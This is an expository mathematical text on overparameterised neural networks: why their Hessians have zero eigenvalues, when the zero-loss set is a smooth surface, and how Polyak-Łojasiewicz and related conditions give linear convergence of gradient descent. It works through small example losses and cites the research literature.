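The Hessian can have many zero eigenvalues even where the loss is positive. *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2020) studies smooth networks in which every hidden layer has more units than there are training examples. With m units in the last hidden layer, N examples and b outputs, the Hessian at any critical point has at least (m + 1 − N)b zero eigenvalues, because each output is a linear function of m + 1 final-layer parameters and N examples can constrain at most N combinations of them. Networks with at least four layers of weights also have a family of critical points, typically at positive loss, where the Hessian of a single-output network has one positive eigenvalue and p − 1 zero eigenvalues.

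### Zeros that more data cannot remove

In the two-unit network above, doubling w₁ and halving a₁ leaves the output unchanged on every input, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any c > 0. The direction of this *rescaling symmetry* increases w₁ and decreases a₁ in equal proportion, which here gives the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0). The same symmetry in the second unit gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, −1). Both vectors are perpendicular to both rows of J. Any further training example adds a row that is also perpendicular to them, so the rank of J never exceeds 4 and at least two eigenvalues of the Hessian stay at zero.

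The symmetry guarantees at least two zeros in total, not two more than p − n. With two examples, these two are among the four zeros already found. With a thousand examples that the network fits exactly, the rank bound guarantees no zeros, but the symmetry still guarantees two. This is compatible with Cooper's count, because the network has only four independently adjustable quantities and generally cannot fit five random targets.

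Duplicated units raise the minimum number of zero eigenvalues. Suppose both hidden units point in the same direction u, with weights c₁u and c₂u. The output is (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂)·ReLU(u·x), and rotating the pairs (a₁, a₂) and (c₁, c₂) by the same small angle leaves it unchanged. Every column of J is a combination of two functions of the input, so J has rank at most 2 and at least four of the six eigenvalues are zero whatever the data. One of these comes from tilting the two units in opposite directions, which leaves the output unchanged to first order. No symmetry produces this direction, and Zhou and colleagues found cubic growth along it. Whether the kernel has the same dimension as the zero-loss set is therefore a separate question.

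Swapping two hidden units also preserves the function but adds no zero eigenvalue, because a swap is a jump and not a continuous motion.

Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, counts both kinds of zero for ReLU networks with two hidden layers. The losses average over all possible inputs, so n is effectively infinite and the rank bound explains none of the zeros. With h units in each hidden layer, rescaling typically accounts for 2h zeros. In one regression problem, the inputs are Gaussian vectors of length d, the target is the sum of ReLU(xᵢ) over the d coordinates, and h = d. At a family of global minima, the Hessian has at least d(d + 2) zeros. For d = 10, that is at least 120 of the 231 eigenvalues, and rescaling explains only 20 of them.

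Most of the remaining zeros arise because the second-layer ReLUs are always active. The first layer outputs non-negative numbers and the second weight matrix has only positive entries, so each second-layer unit receives a positive input and acts linearly. The entries of that matrix can then change without affecting the output as long as each column still sums to one. For the same reason, the Hessian has at least d(d − 1) zero eigenvalues at almost every point where the second layer's weights and biases are positive, including points that are not minima. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth relative, removes these zeros.

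### Approximate symmetries

Symmetries that hold only approximately produce small eigenvalues instead of zeros. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, start with the exact symmetries of a linear network with one hidden layer, N inputs, N hidden units and C outputs. Inserting any invertible N-by-N matrix and its inverse between the layers leaves the network's output unchanged. This gives N² independent symmetry directions, and at an exact fit the Hessian has exactly N² zero eigenvalues. The other NC eigenvalues are generically positive, one for each entry of the matrix that maps inputs to outputs. Test loss A is the case N = C = 1, with one zero and one positive eigenvalue.

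They then move gradually from the linear network (ε = 0) to the ReLU network (ε = 1), using a leaky ReLU with slope 1 − ε for negative inputs. The targets come from a network with the same weights, so every network in the sequence fits them exactly. For N = 20 and C = 3, the network has 460 parameters, and at ε = 0 the Hessian has 400 zero eigenvalues. As ε grows, the 20 zero eigenvalues due to rescaling stay at zero and the other 380 rise, almost all in proportion to ε². At ε = 1, three of those 380 are among the large eigenvalues, along with the original 60, and the remaining 377 are small but positive.

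The ε² law follows from writing the activation as (1 − ε/2)z + (ε/2)|z|. The linear term contributes nothing along its own symmetry directions, so the leading contribution there is the square of the |z| term, which has a factor of (ε/2)². Counting these 377 eigenvalues as zeros would overstate the dimension of the kernel by a factor of nearly 20.

Kühn and Rosenow also tested whether this explains the small eigenvalues of a trained network. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 units and 410,880 parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After partly whitening the inputs, they expected 900 directions of substantial curvature from the corresponding linear network. They computed the leading 5,000 eigenvectors of the ReLU network's Hessian and measured how much of each lay in the linear network's flat directions. A random vector would have 99.8%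 of its squared length in those directions. The leading 900 eigenvectors, apart from nine outliers, lay almost entirely outside them. The eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues lay almost entirely within them, but this is weak evidence because a random vector would too. A one-dimensional convolutional network with about 200 parameters and 11 approximate symmetry directions gives a cleaner test. A random vector would have only 5.5% of its squared length in the symmetry directions, but the eigenvectors with the 11 smallest eigenvalues lay almost entirely within them.

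### Measured spectra

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) made the first exact measurements, on small networks, in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers and 18, 74, 162, 282 or 434 parameters to separate two Gaussian clouds of points in the plane. In each network, two eigenvalues were clearly separated from a *bulk* around zero, and the extra eigenvalues in larger networks all joined the bulk. The same happened with cross-entropy and mean squared error. For the 18-parameter network, Arjevani has since shown analytically that the Hessian has 12 zero and 6 positive eigenvalues at a family of global minima of the loss averaged over all inputs.

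Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, used the decomposition above to argue that the zeros come from having more parameters than examples. To test whether extra parameters affect only the bulk, they trained networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units on the same 1,000 MNIST images, with the same step size and number of steps. They compared the 120 largest eigenvalues of each Hessian and found that the distribution of the large ones did not change shape as the networks grew.

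If those networks had one hidden layer and biases, as in the parameter formula of the 2016 work, they had between 7,960 and 55,660 parameters. With ten outputs per image, the training set has 10,000 outputs, so the rank bound does not guarantee any zero eigenvalues for the smallest network but guarantees at least 45,660 for the largest. The large eigenvalues look alike on both sides of the threshold, which suggests that they depend more on the structure of the data than on p − n.

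The same authors expected about one large eigenvalue per class, because examples of one class have similar gradients. In their main experiment, which used 2 to 50 Gaussian clusters as classes, the number of eigenvalues above the visible gap matched the number of classes. Their other tests were less clear. For a ReLU network with 20 classes, cutting the spectrum at its largest gap gave 4 large eigenvalues, while two other rules gave 21. The size of the large eigenvalues also depends on the training procedure, including the step size.

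Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters on 64-token sequences from wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They found very large negative eigenvalues and concluded that the model had not memorised this text. Cross-entropy is convex in the outputs, so JᵀDJ has no negative eigenvalues, and any in the full Hessian must come from the part that vanishes at an exact fit. The model is therefore far from zero loss on this text. Granziol and Juarev call their plot of the spectrum only indicative, partly because they do not know what data OpenAI trained the model on. They also used only ten steps of the *Lanczos algorithm*, which estimates eigenvalues from repeated products of the Hessian with a vector. Ten steps give at most ten estimates, too few to show much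 about how many of the 120 billion eigenvalues are zero.

### Telling a zero from a small eigenvalue

A computer rarely returns exactly zero. Standard eigenvalue routines make errors of roughly the machine precision times the sharpness. For the six-parameter network above, a zero could show up in 32-bit arithmetic as anything up to about 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size, with either sign. Several checks help to separate such values from small positive eigenvalues:

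- Repeat the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding errors shrink by a factor of several hundred million, while a genuine eigenvalue stays where it was.
- At an exact fit, compute the singular values of J instead of the eigenvalues of H. Each eigenvalue is the square of a singular value, so an eigenvalue 10⁻¹⁰ times the sharpness, which 32-bit rounding would swamp, corresponds to a singular value 10⁻⁵ times the largest, which it would not.
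- Multiply J by the known symmetry directions. This confirms a predicted zero without an eigenvalue calculation.
- Add training examples that the model also fits. Zeros due to p > n can disappear, but those due to symmetry cannot.

In large models the Hessian is too big to write down, and one approximates its product with a unit vector v by the difference quotient

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε

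A large ε lets higher derivatives distort the result, and a small one magnifies rounding errors. Granziol and Juarev estimate that the best ε leaves an error of about 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in the 16-bit format bfloat16. On the language model Pythia-160M, isolated large eigenvalues were visible for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The Lanczos algorithm also produces spurious copies of eigenvalues as rounding errors accumulate, so the number of values it returns near zero is not the dimension of the kernel.

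### Near zero loss is not zero loss

Training stops at a small positive loss, where the residual part of the Hessian is still present. In Sagun, Bottou and LeCun's two-cloud experiment, the gradient norm was about 10⁻⁴ at the end of training, and they concluded that training does not, strictly speaking, reach a critical point. Their Hessians still had small negative eigenvalues, which cannot occur at an exact fit.

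The negative eigenvalue of test loss A at (1.1, 1.1) arises in the same way. In the symmetry direction (1, −1), the Jacobian part is zero and the residual part contributes minus the residual, which is −0.21. At (0.9, 0.9) the residual is −0.19, so the curvature in the same direction is +0.19. This can happen even though the rescaling symmetry is exact, because the symmetry keeps the loss constant along a curve, and a straight step along the curve's tangent changes ab.

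The error in the zero eigenvalues shrinks more slowly than the loss. With one residual, |r| = √(2L), so a loss of 10⁻⁶ leaves a residual of about 0.0014, and the "zero" eigenvalue in loss A is then also about 0.0014. A genuine eigenvalue of 10⁻⁴ could not be distinguished from this error, even though most people would call the loss zero. Deng and colleagues find the same square-root relation in deep linear networks, where the residual part decays at half the exponential rate of the loss. Training further therefore gives another test, because the eigenvalues that are zero at the minimum keep falling with √L while the others level off.

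Analysing JᵀJ alone avoids the problem, because its symmetry zeros are exact at any loss. Kühn and Rosenow point out that JᵀJ is the Hessian of a loss whose targets are the network's current outputs, which the current parameters fit exactly. But JᵀJ has no negative curvature, so it cannot show that the real loss still has a direction of descent.

The same argument doesn't work for cross-entropy, because its first and second derivatives shrink together. For example, with the logistic loss of the model ab, the smaller of the two positive Hessian eigenvalues at a = b = √10 comes entirely from the residual part. The Hessian still has some zero eigenvalues, because adding the same number to every class score leaves the class probabilities unchanged. In the final layer's parameters, this symmetry is a straight-line shift, so the loss is constant along fixed directions v, and Hv = 0 wherever the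 Hessian H exists. H therefore has at least h + 1 zero eigenvalues, where h is the width of the last hidden layer, as Arjevani proves for two classes.

ReLU kinks cause a further error in the computed Hessian when the loss is positive. Arjevani's example is the average of ReLU(x − w) over a standard Gaussian x. Its second derivative at w = 0 is about 0.40, but automatic differentiation returns 0 for almost every sampled x, so the average of the computed values is 0 however many samples one takes. At an exact fit under squared loss, the missing terms are zero because the residuals are zero. Away from an exact fit, the true curvature may be nonzero even where the computed value is zero.

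## Whether the zero-loss set is a smooth surface

A zero eigenvalue of the Hessian can be harmless or harmful, and the loss along the flat direction is not enough to tell which. Along flat directions, loss A at (1 + t, 1 − t) and loss B at (t, t) both equal ½t⁴. But (1 + t, 1 − t) is only about 0.7t² from an exact fit of A, because the hyperbola curves gently away from the line, while (t, t) is at distance t from the nearest exact fit of B. So in A the parameters stay very close to the zero-loss set. In B they move away from it, but the loss rises too slowly to affect the second derivatives.

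### Comparing the kernel with the tangent space

A vector v is *tangent* to the zero-loss set at an exact fit if some smooth curve of exact fits passes through the point with velocity v. Every tangent vector lies in the kernel of the Hessian, and the test is whether the kernel contains any other vectors.

If the Hessian's kernel contains only directions tangent to the zero-loss set, the loss curves upwards in all directions perpendicular to the set. If this holds at every point of a smooth piece of the set, the loss has the *Morse-Bott property* there, and gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to the set at a linear rate. If the kernel is larger, convergence is usually slower.

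Even where the zero-loss set is smooth, the kernel of the Hessian can be larger than the tangent space. For example, the loss ½x⁴, as a function of x and y, is zero on the line x = 0. Its Hessian is also zero there, so the kernel is the whole plane rather than just the tangent line.

### The regular value theorem

The usual way to show that the test succeeds is to use the rank of the Jacobian J. Let F be the smooth function that maps the p parameters to the n predictions, and let y be the vector of targets. By the *regular value theorem*, if J has full rank n at every θ with F(θ) = y, then the set of exact fits is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension p − n, and its tangent space at each point is the kernel of J.

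To see why, pick n linearly independent columns of J at an exact fit. By the implicit function theorem, the n equations F(θ) = y determine the corresponding n parameters as smooth functions of the other p − n near that point, so the set is locally the graph of a smooth function. Predictions stay constant along any curve in this graph, so its velocity v satisfies Jv = 0. The tangent space therefore lies in the kernel of J, and the two coincide because both have dimension p − n. At an exact fit the Hessian has the same kernel as J, so the test succeeds. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives this result as a lemma.

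For loss A, J = (b, a) vanishes only at the origin, which is not on the hyperbola ab = 1. By the theorem, the hyperbola is therefore a smooth curve, with dimension p − n = 1. Its tangent direction at (a, b) is (a, −b), which spans the kernel of J.

Full rank of J is sufficient but not necessary for the zero-loss set to be smooth. If the training set for A contains its one example twice, n is 2 and J has rank 1, so J does not have full rank, but the hyperbola and the kernel are unchanged.

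### Two crossing lines

The zero-loss set of loss B consists of the two coordinate axes. At a point (a, 0) with a ≠ 0, the Hessian has eigenvalue 0 along the axis and a² across it, so the test succeeds. At the origin the Hessian is zero and its kernel is the whole plane, but the only tangent vectors are those along one of the axes. These do not form a linear space, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are tangent but their sum is not. No change of coordinates makes the set a smooth curve near the origin, because removing the origin splits the crossing into four pieces, while removing an interior point from a short piece of curve leaves two.

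The distance from (a, b) to the nearest axis is the smaller of |a| and |b|, so B equals half the square of this distance times the square of the larger of the two absolute values. B grows quadratically with distance from the zero-loss set, but the coefficient falls to zero where the axes cross. At a loss of 5 × 10⁻⁹, the nearest exact fit is about 0.0001 away if the parameters are near (1, 0), but 0.01 away if they are at (0.01, 0.01).

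Musat proves that where J has full rank, the gradient becomes perpendicular to the zero-loss set as the parameters approach it. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and any tangent vector is at most a constant times the distance to the set. This fails for B at the origin. At (t, 2t) the nearest exact fit is (0, 2t), where the tangent is vertical, and the gradient is (4t³, 2t³). The angle between the gradient and the vertical axis is therefore about 63° however small t is, instead of approaching 90°.

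The same crossing occurs in small networks. *On Minimal Representations of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Dereich and Kassing, 2021) considers a network with one hidden unit, v·ReLU(wx + b₁) + b₂, that must output zero on every input x. Either v or w must be zero, and b₂ must cancel any constant that remains. The solutions form two pieces, each two-dimensional, that meet along the line where v, w and b₂ are all zero.

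### Why almost every set of targets avoids crossings

A parameter setting is a *singular point* if J has rank below n there. This differs from having a singular Hessian, which is true of every exact fit when p > n. The model ab has only one singular point, the origin, so its zero-loss set crosses itself only when the target is 0.

Sard's theorem, used above to count zero eigenvalues, extends this to any sufficiently smooth model. The model's predictions at singular points have zero volume in the space of targets. The proof is short for one parameter and one residual. Suppose the prediction f has a second derivative of absolute value at most C on the interval from 0 to 1, and cut the interval into N equal pieces. If a piece contains a point where f′ = 0, then |f′| is at most C/N throughout that piece, so f varies by at most C/N² there. There are at most N such pieces, so the values of f at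 its singular points fit into intervals of total length at most C/N, which goes to zero as N grows.

This count fails for overparameterised models. With p parameters there are about Nᵖ small cubes. Near a singular point J flattens at least one of the n output directions, so the predictions from one cube fill a volume of order 1/Nⁿ⁺¹. The total volume is of order Nᵖ⁻ⁿ⁻¹, which shrinks as N grows only if p ≤ n. For p > n the proof needs higher derivatives, and the theorem requires the predictions to be continuously differentiable p − n + 1 times, which is 901 times for 1,000 parameters and 100 residuals.

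Musat proves that for almost every dataset the zero-loss set contains no singular points. Cooper's earlier dimension count uses the same argument. Musat applies the theorem to *grokking*, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. In Musat's explanation, a penalty on the size of the weights moves the network slowly along the zero-loss set, and this movement is easiest to analyse if the set is smooth.

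A result that holds for almost every target vector can still fail for a particular one. Class labels coded as 0 and 1 give only a finite set of target vectors, which has zero volume, so the result could fail for all of them.

### Targets from a smaller network

A teacher network with m₀ hidden neurons, d inputs and no biases has (d + 1)m₀ parameters, so the target vectors it can produce form a set of at most that dimension. When n exceeds (d + 1)m₀, this set has zero volume in the space of targets, so all of these targets could be among the exceptions that Sard's theorem allows.

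Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, worked out what happens for a large class of smooth activations. Their smallest example has two inputs, a student a₁exp(w₁·x) + a₂exp(w₂·x) with six parameters, and a teacher c·exp(u·x), where c is not zero. The student reproduces the teacher on all inputs in two ways:

- Both student neurons have the weight vector u, and their output weights add up to c. This *shared branch* is one-dimensional.
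- One student neuron copies the teacher, and the other has output weight zero and any weight vector. This *spare branch* is two-dimensional, and there is a second one with the neurons swapped.

With few training examples, there are also exact fits that agree with the teacher only on the training inputs. For typical inputs, the table gives the dimensions of the whole zero-loss set and of the kernel near a typical point of each branch.

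| Branch | Set, n = 3 | Kernel, n = 3 | Set, n = 5 | Kernel, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Spare | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

On the shared branch, every column of J is a combination of three functions of the input: exp(u·x) and its products with x₁ and x₂. The rank of J is therefore at most 3, and the kernel has at least three dimensions however many examples there are. With three examples, the zero-loss set is three-dimensional and accounts for the whole kernel. Five examples rule out the nearby fits that disagree with the teacher on other inputs, but they do not shrink the kernel. Two kernel directions then no longer lie along the zero-loss set, so their zero eigenvalues change from harmless to harmful. These directions are opposite tilts of the two weight vectors, as with duplicated ReLU units.

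On the spare branch, the unused neuron adds a fourth function, exp(w₂·x), so the rank can reach 4, which reduces the kernel's dimension to that of the branch. The rank stays below 4 at some points, including the one where w₂ = u and the two branches meet.

For wider networks, Luo and colleagues prove a criterion based on duplicate neurons. Given enough training examples, the Morse-Bott property holds at almost every point of a branch if exactly one student neuron copies each teacher neuron and at most two student neurons share any other weight vector. Otherwise it fails at every point of the branch, and each excess copy adds d surplus flat directions. Branches of the same dimension can differ in whether they have the property. With three student neurons and one teacher neuron, the branch with two copies of the teacher and one spare neuron and the branch with one copy and two spare neurons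 that cancel each other both have dimension d + 1, but only the second has the property.

Surplus neurons cause the non-smoothness in all these examples. Dereich and Kassing prove that when a ReLU network with one hidden layer has the fewest neurons that can represent its function, the parameter settings that represent that function form a smooth surface. In practice, nobody knows this minimum for real data, and networks are usually much wider than they need to be.

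### Nearly singular points

Sard's theorem does not rule out tiny singular values. For the model ab with target y, the positive Hessian eigenvalue has a minimum of 2|y| on the zero-loss set, reached where |a| = |b|. The set crosses itself only when y = 0. If y is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, this has probability zero, but the minimum eigenvalue is below 0.02 with probability 1%.

When the zero-loss set is smooth but nearly crosses itself, the loss farther out is also close to that of a true crossing. For y = 10⁻⁶, the hyperbola comes within 0.0014 of the origin. At (0.01, 0.01), the loss is ½(10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁶)², within 2% of loss B at the same point. Gradient descent that starts there behaves almost as if the lines crossed, and the smoothness of the set matters only much closer to the origin.

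Depth can also make J nearly rank-deficient. *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks* (Chen and Moore, 2025) proves that J has full rank if the input dimension exceeds the number of training examples, the inputs are linearly independent, the slope of the activation is never zero, and every weight matrix after the first has full rank. But the derivatives with respect to early layers contain one activation slope per layer, and these slopes can be small. A smoothed ReLU has a slope close to zero for negative inputs, and a slope of 0.1 in each of ten layers multiplies these derivatives by 10⁻¹⁰. Chen and Moore conclude that the conditioning of the problem worsens with depth. They do not measure it in trained networks, so their argument does not show how often training reaches points where J is nearly rank-deficient.

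### ReLU networks

Sard's theorem does not apply to ReLU networks as a whole, because they are not smooth. It does apply inside each region between kinks, where the predictions are polynomials in the parameters, so for almost every set of targets the zero-loss set has no singular points there. But on the boundaries between regions, the zero-loss set can have corners whatever the targets are. For example, the model b + ReLU(w) fits the target y wherever b = y − ReLU(w). This set is horizontal for w < 0 and slopes downwards for w > 0, so it has a corner at w = 0 for every y.

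### Where singular points lie in deep and ReLU networks

Some singular points are easy to find in deep networks. Chen and Moore point out that J has rank 1 in a single-output network whose weights and biases are all zero, and that its rank also drops if a whole ReLU layer is off on every training example. In both cases the network gives the same output on all examples, so it fits the data exactly only if all the targets are equal.

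Neurons that no longer affect the output are a more general source of singularities. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025) study deep networks with polynomial activations of high degree and typical coefficients in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*. Almost every function that such a fully connected network can compute comes from finitely many parameter settings. If all the outgoing weights of some neuron are zero, however, its incoming weights can take any value, so the function comes from a continuum of settings. They prove that the functions computed by such *subnetworks* are often singular points of the set of functions that the full network can compute. This set is different from the zero-loss set. In convolutional networks, for example, the set of functions can be singular at functions whose parameters are not degenerate.

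They also prove that, in fully connected networks, subnetworks contain critical points of the squared loss with positive probability over the choice of dataset. This is consistent with Sard's argument, because that argument covers only exact fits and these critical points typically have positive loss.

*Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training can reach singular points. It analyses *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. For each hidden neuron, gradient flow conserves the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights. This confines training to a set determined by the initial weights. That set is singular only where zero weights cut a group of neurons off from both the inputs and the outputs. If the initial weights are drawn independently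 from a continuous distribution, the set has such points with probability zero. Even when it has them, gradient flow cannot reach them in finite time.

Gradient flow on the model ab also conserves a² − b². On loss B, gradient flow from (1, 0.5) therefore ends at about (0.87, 0), well away from the crossing at the origin. It converges to the origin only if it starts with |a| = |b|, and it takes infinitely long to get there.

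This protection does not cover duplicated neurons. Two ReLU neurons with the same direction and nonzero weights are still connected to the inputs and outputs, so they are not singular in Nurisso and colleagues' sense, although the kernel can be too large there. The conservation law also holds only approximately for finite steps, and penalties on the weights break it. In a network with one hidden layer trained on a breast cancer dataset, a penalty designed to disconnect neurons cut off about 18 of the 20 hidden neurons, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights had a similar effect. All 20 stayed connected with a squared penalty or no penalty.

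## What replaces a positive definite Hessian when the set is smooth

A positive definite Hessian at a minimum makes the loss rise in every direction from that point. Near a smooth zero-loss set, the loss only has to rise with distance from the set. Four conditions express this using different quantities, and they are nearly equivalent for twice continuously differentiable losses.

### Four local conditions

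Let S be the zero-loss set, θ* a point in it, and dist(θ, S) the distance from θ to the nearest point in S. Each condition has a constant μ > 0, and the last three must hold for all θ in some neighbourhood of θ*.

- *Morse-Bott*, the property from the previous section, now with a constant: S is a smooth surface near θ*, and vᵀH(θ*)v ≥ μ‖v‖² for every v perpendicular to it there.
- *Polyak-Łojasiewicz* (PL): ‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ L(θ).
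- *Error bound*: ‖∇L(θ)‖ ≥ μ dist(θ, S).
- *Quadratic growth*: L(θ) ≥ ½μ dist(θ, S)².

For the one-parameter loss ½μx², the distance to the minimum is |x| and the slope has size μ|x|, so all three inequalities are equalities. If the minimum loss is positive, L minus its minimum takes the place of L. Some authors leave out the factor of 2 in PL, which changes the meaning of μ.

PL is the oldest of the four in optimisation. According to *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026), a retrospective on the work that named the condition, Polyak and Łojasiewicz each published it in 1963. Polyak used it to prove linear convergence of gradient descent. Łojasiewicz showed that every real-analytic function satisfies a similar inequality near each critical point, though possibly with a different exponent. Linear least squares satisfies PL even when it has infinitely many solutions.

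### Why the four are equivalent

Rebjock and Boumal prove that if the loss is twice continuously differentiable, each condition implies the other three near the same point. The implied conditions may hold only in a smaller neighbourhood and with a smaller μ, but μ can be kept arbitrarily close to its original value.

To see why, take θ near θ*, let y be the nearest exact fit, and let v = θ − y. Up to errors that become negligible as v shrinks, Taylor's theorem gives L(θ) ≈ ½vᵀH(y)v and ∇L(θ) ≈ H(y)v. Three links of the chain are then short:

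1. Morse-Bott implies quadratic growth. The vector v is perpendicular to S, so ½vᵀH(y)v is at least about ½μ‖v‖².
2. Quadratic growth implies the error bound. It forces vᵀH(y)v to be at least μ‖v‖², so H(y)v, which is approximately the gradient, has length at least μ‖v‖.
3. The error bound implies PL. The loss is about ½v·∇L, which is at most ½‖v‖‖∇L‖, and the error bound limits ‖v‖ to ‖∇L‖/μ.

The last implication, from PL to Morse-Bott, is harder to prove because PL does not assume that the exact fits form a surface. At a small distance t from an exact fit, along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue κ > 0, the loss is about ½κt² and the gradient has length about κt. PL then requires κ²t² ≥ μκt², or κ ≥ μ, so every Hessian eigenvalue at a nearby exact fit is either zero or at least μ. Eigenvalues vary continuously and so cannot jump between 0 and μ, which means the number d of positive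 ones is the same at all nearby exact fits.

By the implicit function theorem, the points near θ* where the gradient has no component along the d eigenvectors of the Hessian at θ* with positive eigenvalues form a smooth surface of dimension p − d. This surface contains S near θ*. Rebjock and Boumal show that near θ* the gradient lies almost entirely in those d directions, so on the surface the whole gradient is zero, and by PL so is the loss. The surface is therefore S near θ*. The gradient is zero along S, so the tangent space of S at θ* lies in the kernel of the Hessian. Both have dimension p − d, so they are equal.

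If the loss is twice continuously differentiable, all four conditions therefore fail wherever the zero-loss set crosses itself. For loss B, the squared gradient norm is 2(a² + b²) times the loss, and a² + b² tends to zero at the origin, so no positive μ works there.

### What changes with only one continuous derivative

Rebjock and Boumal give two examples of what can go wrong without a continuous second derivative. The first is

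f(x, y) = x²y² / (x² + y²)

This function has a continuous gradient and satisfies PL with μ = ½, yet its minima form a cross. It equals 2B divided by the squared distance from the origin, which removes B's slow growth near the origin. The ratio ‖∇f‖²/f is 4(x⁶ + y⁶)/(x² + y²)³, which is at least 1. The earlier argument does not apply because the Hessian is discontinuous at the crossing. The curvature across each axis is 2 all the way to the origin, so the limiting Hessian depends on which axis is followed there.

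The second example is x²(2 + sin(1/√|x|)). It is at least x², so quadratic growth holds at zero. But it has other local minima arbitrarily close to zero, where the function is positive and its gradient is zero. PL and the error bound therefore fail, and gradient descent can stop at one of these minima.

Half the squared distance to any closed convex set satisfies PL with μ = 1, even if the set has corners. An example is the loss ½ReLU(w)², which is half the squared distance to the half-line w ≤ 0. This loss has no Hessian at w = 0, but it satisfies PL there, and the convergence proof below does not use the Hessian.

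### From PL to a linear rate

Suppose the gradient changes by at most Λ per unit of distance near θ*. For a smooth loss, this means that no Hessian eigenvalue there exceeds Λ in size. A gradient step of size η then satisfies

L(θ − η∇L) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ½Λη)‖∇L(θ)‖²

With η = 1/Λ, the loss falls by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2Λ). By PL, this is at least (μ/Λ)L, so

Lₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − μ/Λ) Lₖ

This proves a linear rate. Any step size below 2/Λ gives one too, with a different factor, while larger steps need a different argument.

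The converse also holds if the gradient changes at a rate of at most Λ. Suppose each gradient descent step of fixed size η from a nearby point removes at least a fraction c of the loss. A step can lower the loss by at most η(1 + ½Λη)‖∇L‖², so η(1 + ½Λη)‖∇L‖² ≥ cL, which is a PL inequality. *Smooth, globally Polyak-Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares* (2026) describes PL as essentially necessary for linear rates with constant steps, though adaptive step sizes can help when it fails.

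The proof still has a gap, because PL holds only near θ* and the iterates might leave that region. Bounding the total distance travelled closes it. At η = 1/Λ, each step has length η‖∇Lₖ‖ and lowers the loss by at least half of η‖∇Lₖ‖². Hence

√Lₖ − √Lₖ₊₁ ≥ (Lₖ − Lₖ₊₁) / (2√Lₖ) ≥ η‖∇Lₖ‖² / (4√Lₖ) ≥ (√(2μ)/4) · η‖∇Lₖ‖

where the last inequality uses PL. Adding this up over all steps, the square roots cancel in pairs, and the total distance is at most √(8L₀/μ). A start close enough to θ* therefore never leaves the region. The bound is only twice √(2L₀/μ), the largest distance to S that quadratic growth allows.

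Because the iterates travel a finite total distance, they converge to a single point instead of drifting along S forever. A falling loss alone does not guarantee convergence to S. Rebjock and Boumal give the example of the loss eˣy², which is zero on the line y = 0, with an update that replaces x by x − y² and leaves y unchanged. The loss falls at every step and the steps are short near the line, but the distance to the line never changes.

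The limit in this theorem depends on the starting point, whereas the textbook theorem specifies it in advance. It lies in S, at most √(8L₀/μ) from the starting point.

### The constant comes from the Jacobian

For the squared loss, PL follows from first derivatives. Since ∇L = Jᵀr,

‖∇L‖² = rᵀJJᵀr ≥ λ_min(JJᵀ)‖r‖² = 2λ_min(JJᵀ) L

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. PL therefore holds with constant μ wherever λ_min(JJᵀ) ≥ μ. Liu and colleagues use this as their main test, and much of the literature calls JJᵀ the *tangent kernel*. It is n by n, so the p − n or more zero eigenvalues of the Hessian never enter.

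In the earlier ReLU network with six parameters, JJᵀ has eigenvalues of about 8.4 and 15.6 at the exact fit. Near that fit, gradient descent with step size 1/15.6 should cut the loss by at least about 54% per step, even though the Hessian has four zero eigenvalues.

The test requires J to have rank n, so it always fails when n > p. Passing it is sufficient for PL but not necessary. If the training set for loss A contains its example twice, JJᵀ has a zero eigenvalue, but PL still holds because the two residuals are always equal and r has no component along the corresponding eigenvector. If the two copies have different targets, say 1 and 2, the gradient vanishes at ab = 1.5 while the loss is ¼, so PL fails. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if JJᵀ is singular at a point, there are targets for which PL fails there.

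### Loss A, step by step

For A, J = (b, a) and JJᵀ is the single number a² + b². Hence

‖∇A‖² = 2(a² + b²) A

On the hyperbola ab = 1, a² + b² is at least 2, so PL holds near every exact fit. The textbook argument failed at (1, 1) because the smallest Hessian eigenvalue there is 0, but PL holds in a small enough neighbourhood of that point with a constant as close to 2 as we like.

Start at (2, 0.6), where the prediction is 1.2, and use η = 0.1.

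| Step | a | b | Loss | Loss ÷ previous loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.600 | 0.0200 | – |
| 1 | 1.988 | 0.560 | 0.00642 | 0.321 |
| 2 | 1.982 | 0.537 | 0.00212 | 0.330 |
| 3 | 1.978 | 0.525 | 0.00071 | 0.335 |

Along this path, a² + b² stays above 4.15 and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue stays below 4.48. With μ = 4.15 and Λ = 4.48, the one-step inequality guarantees a ratio of at most 0.356, slightly above the observed ratios. The iterates converge to about (1.973, 0.507), which is 0.097 from the starting point and within the path-length bound of 0.197. If the two starting values are swapped, the iterates converge to about (0.507, 1.973).

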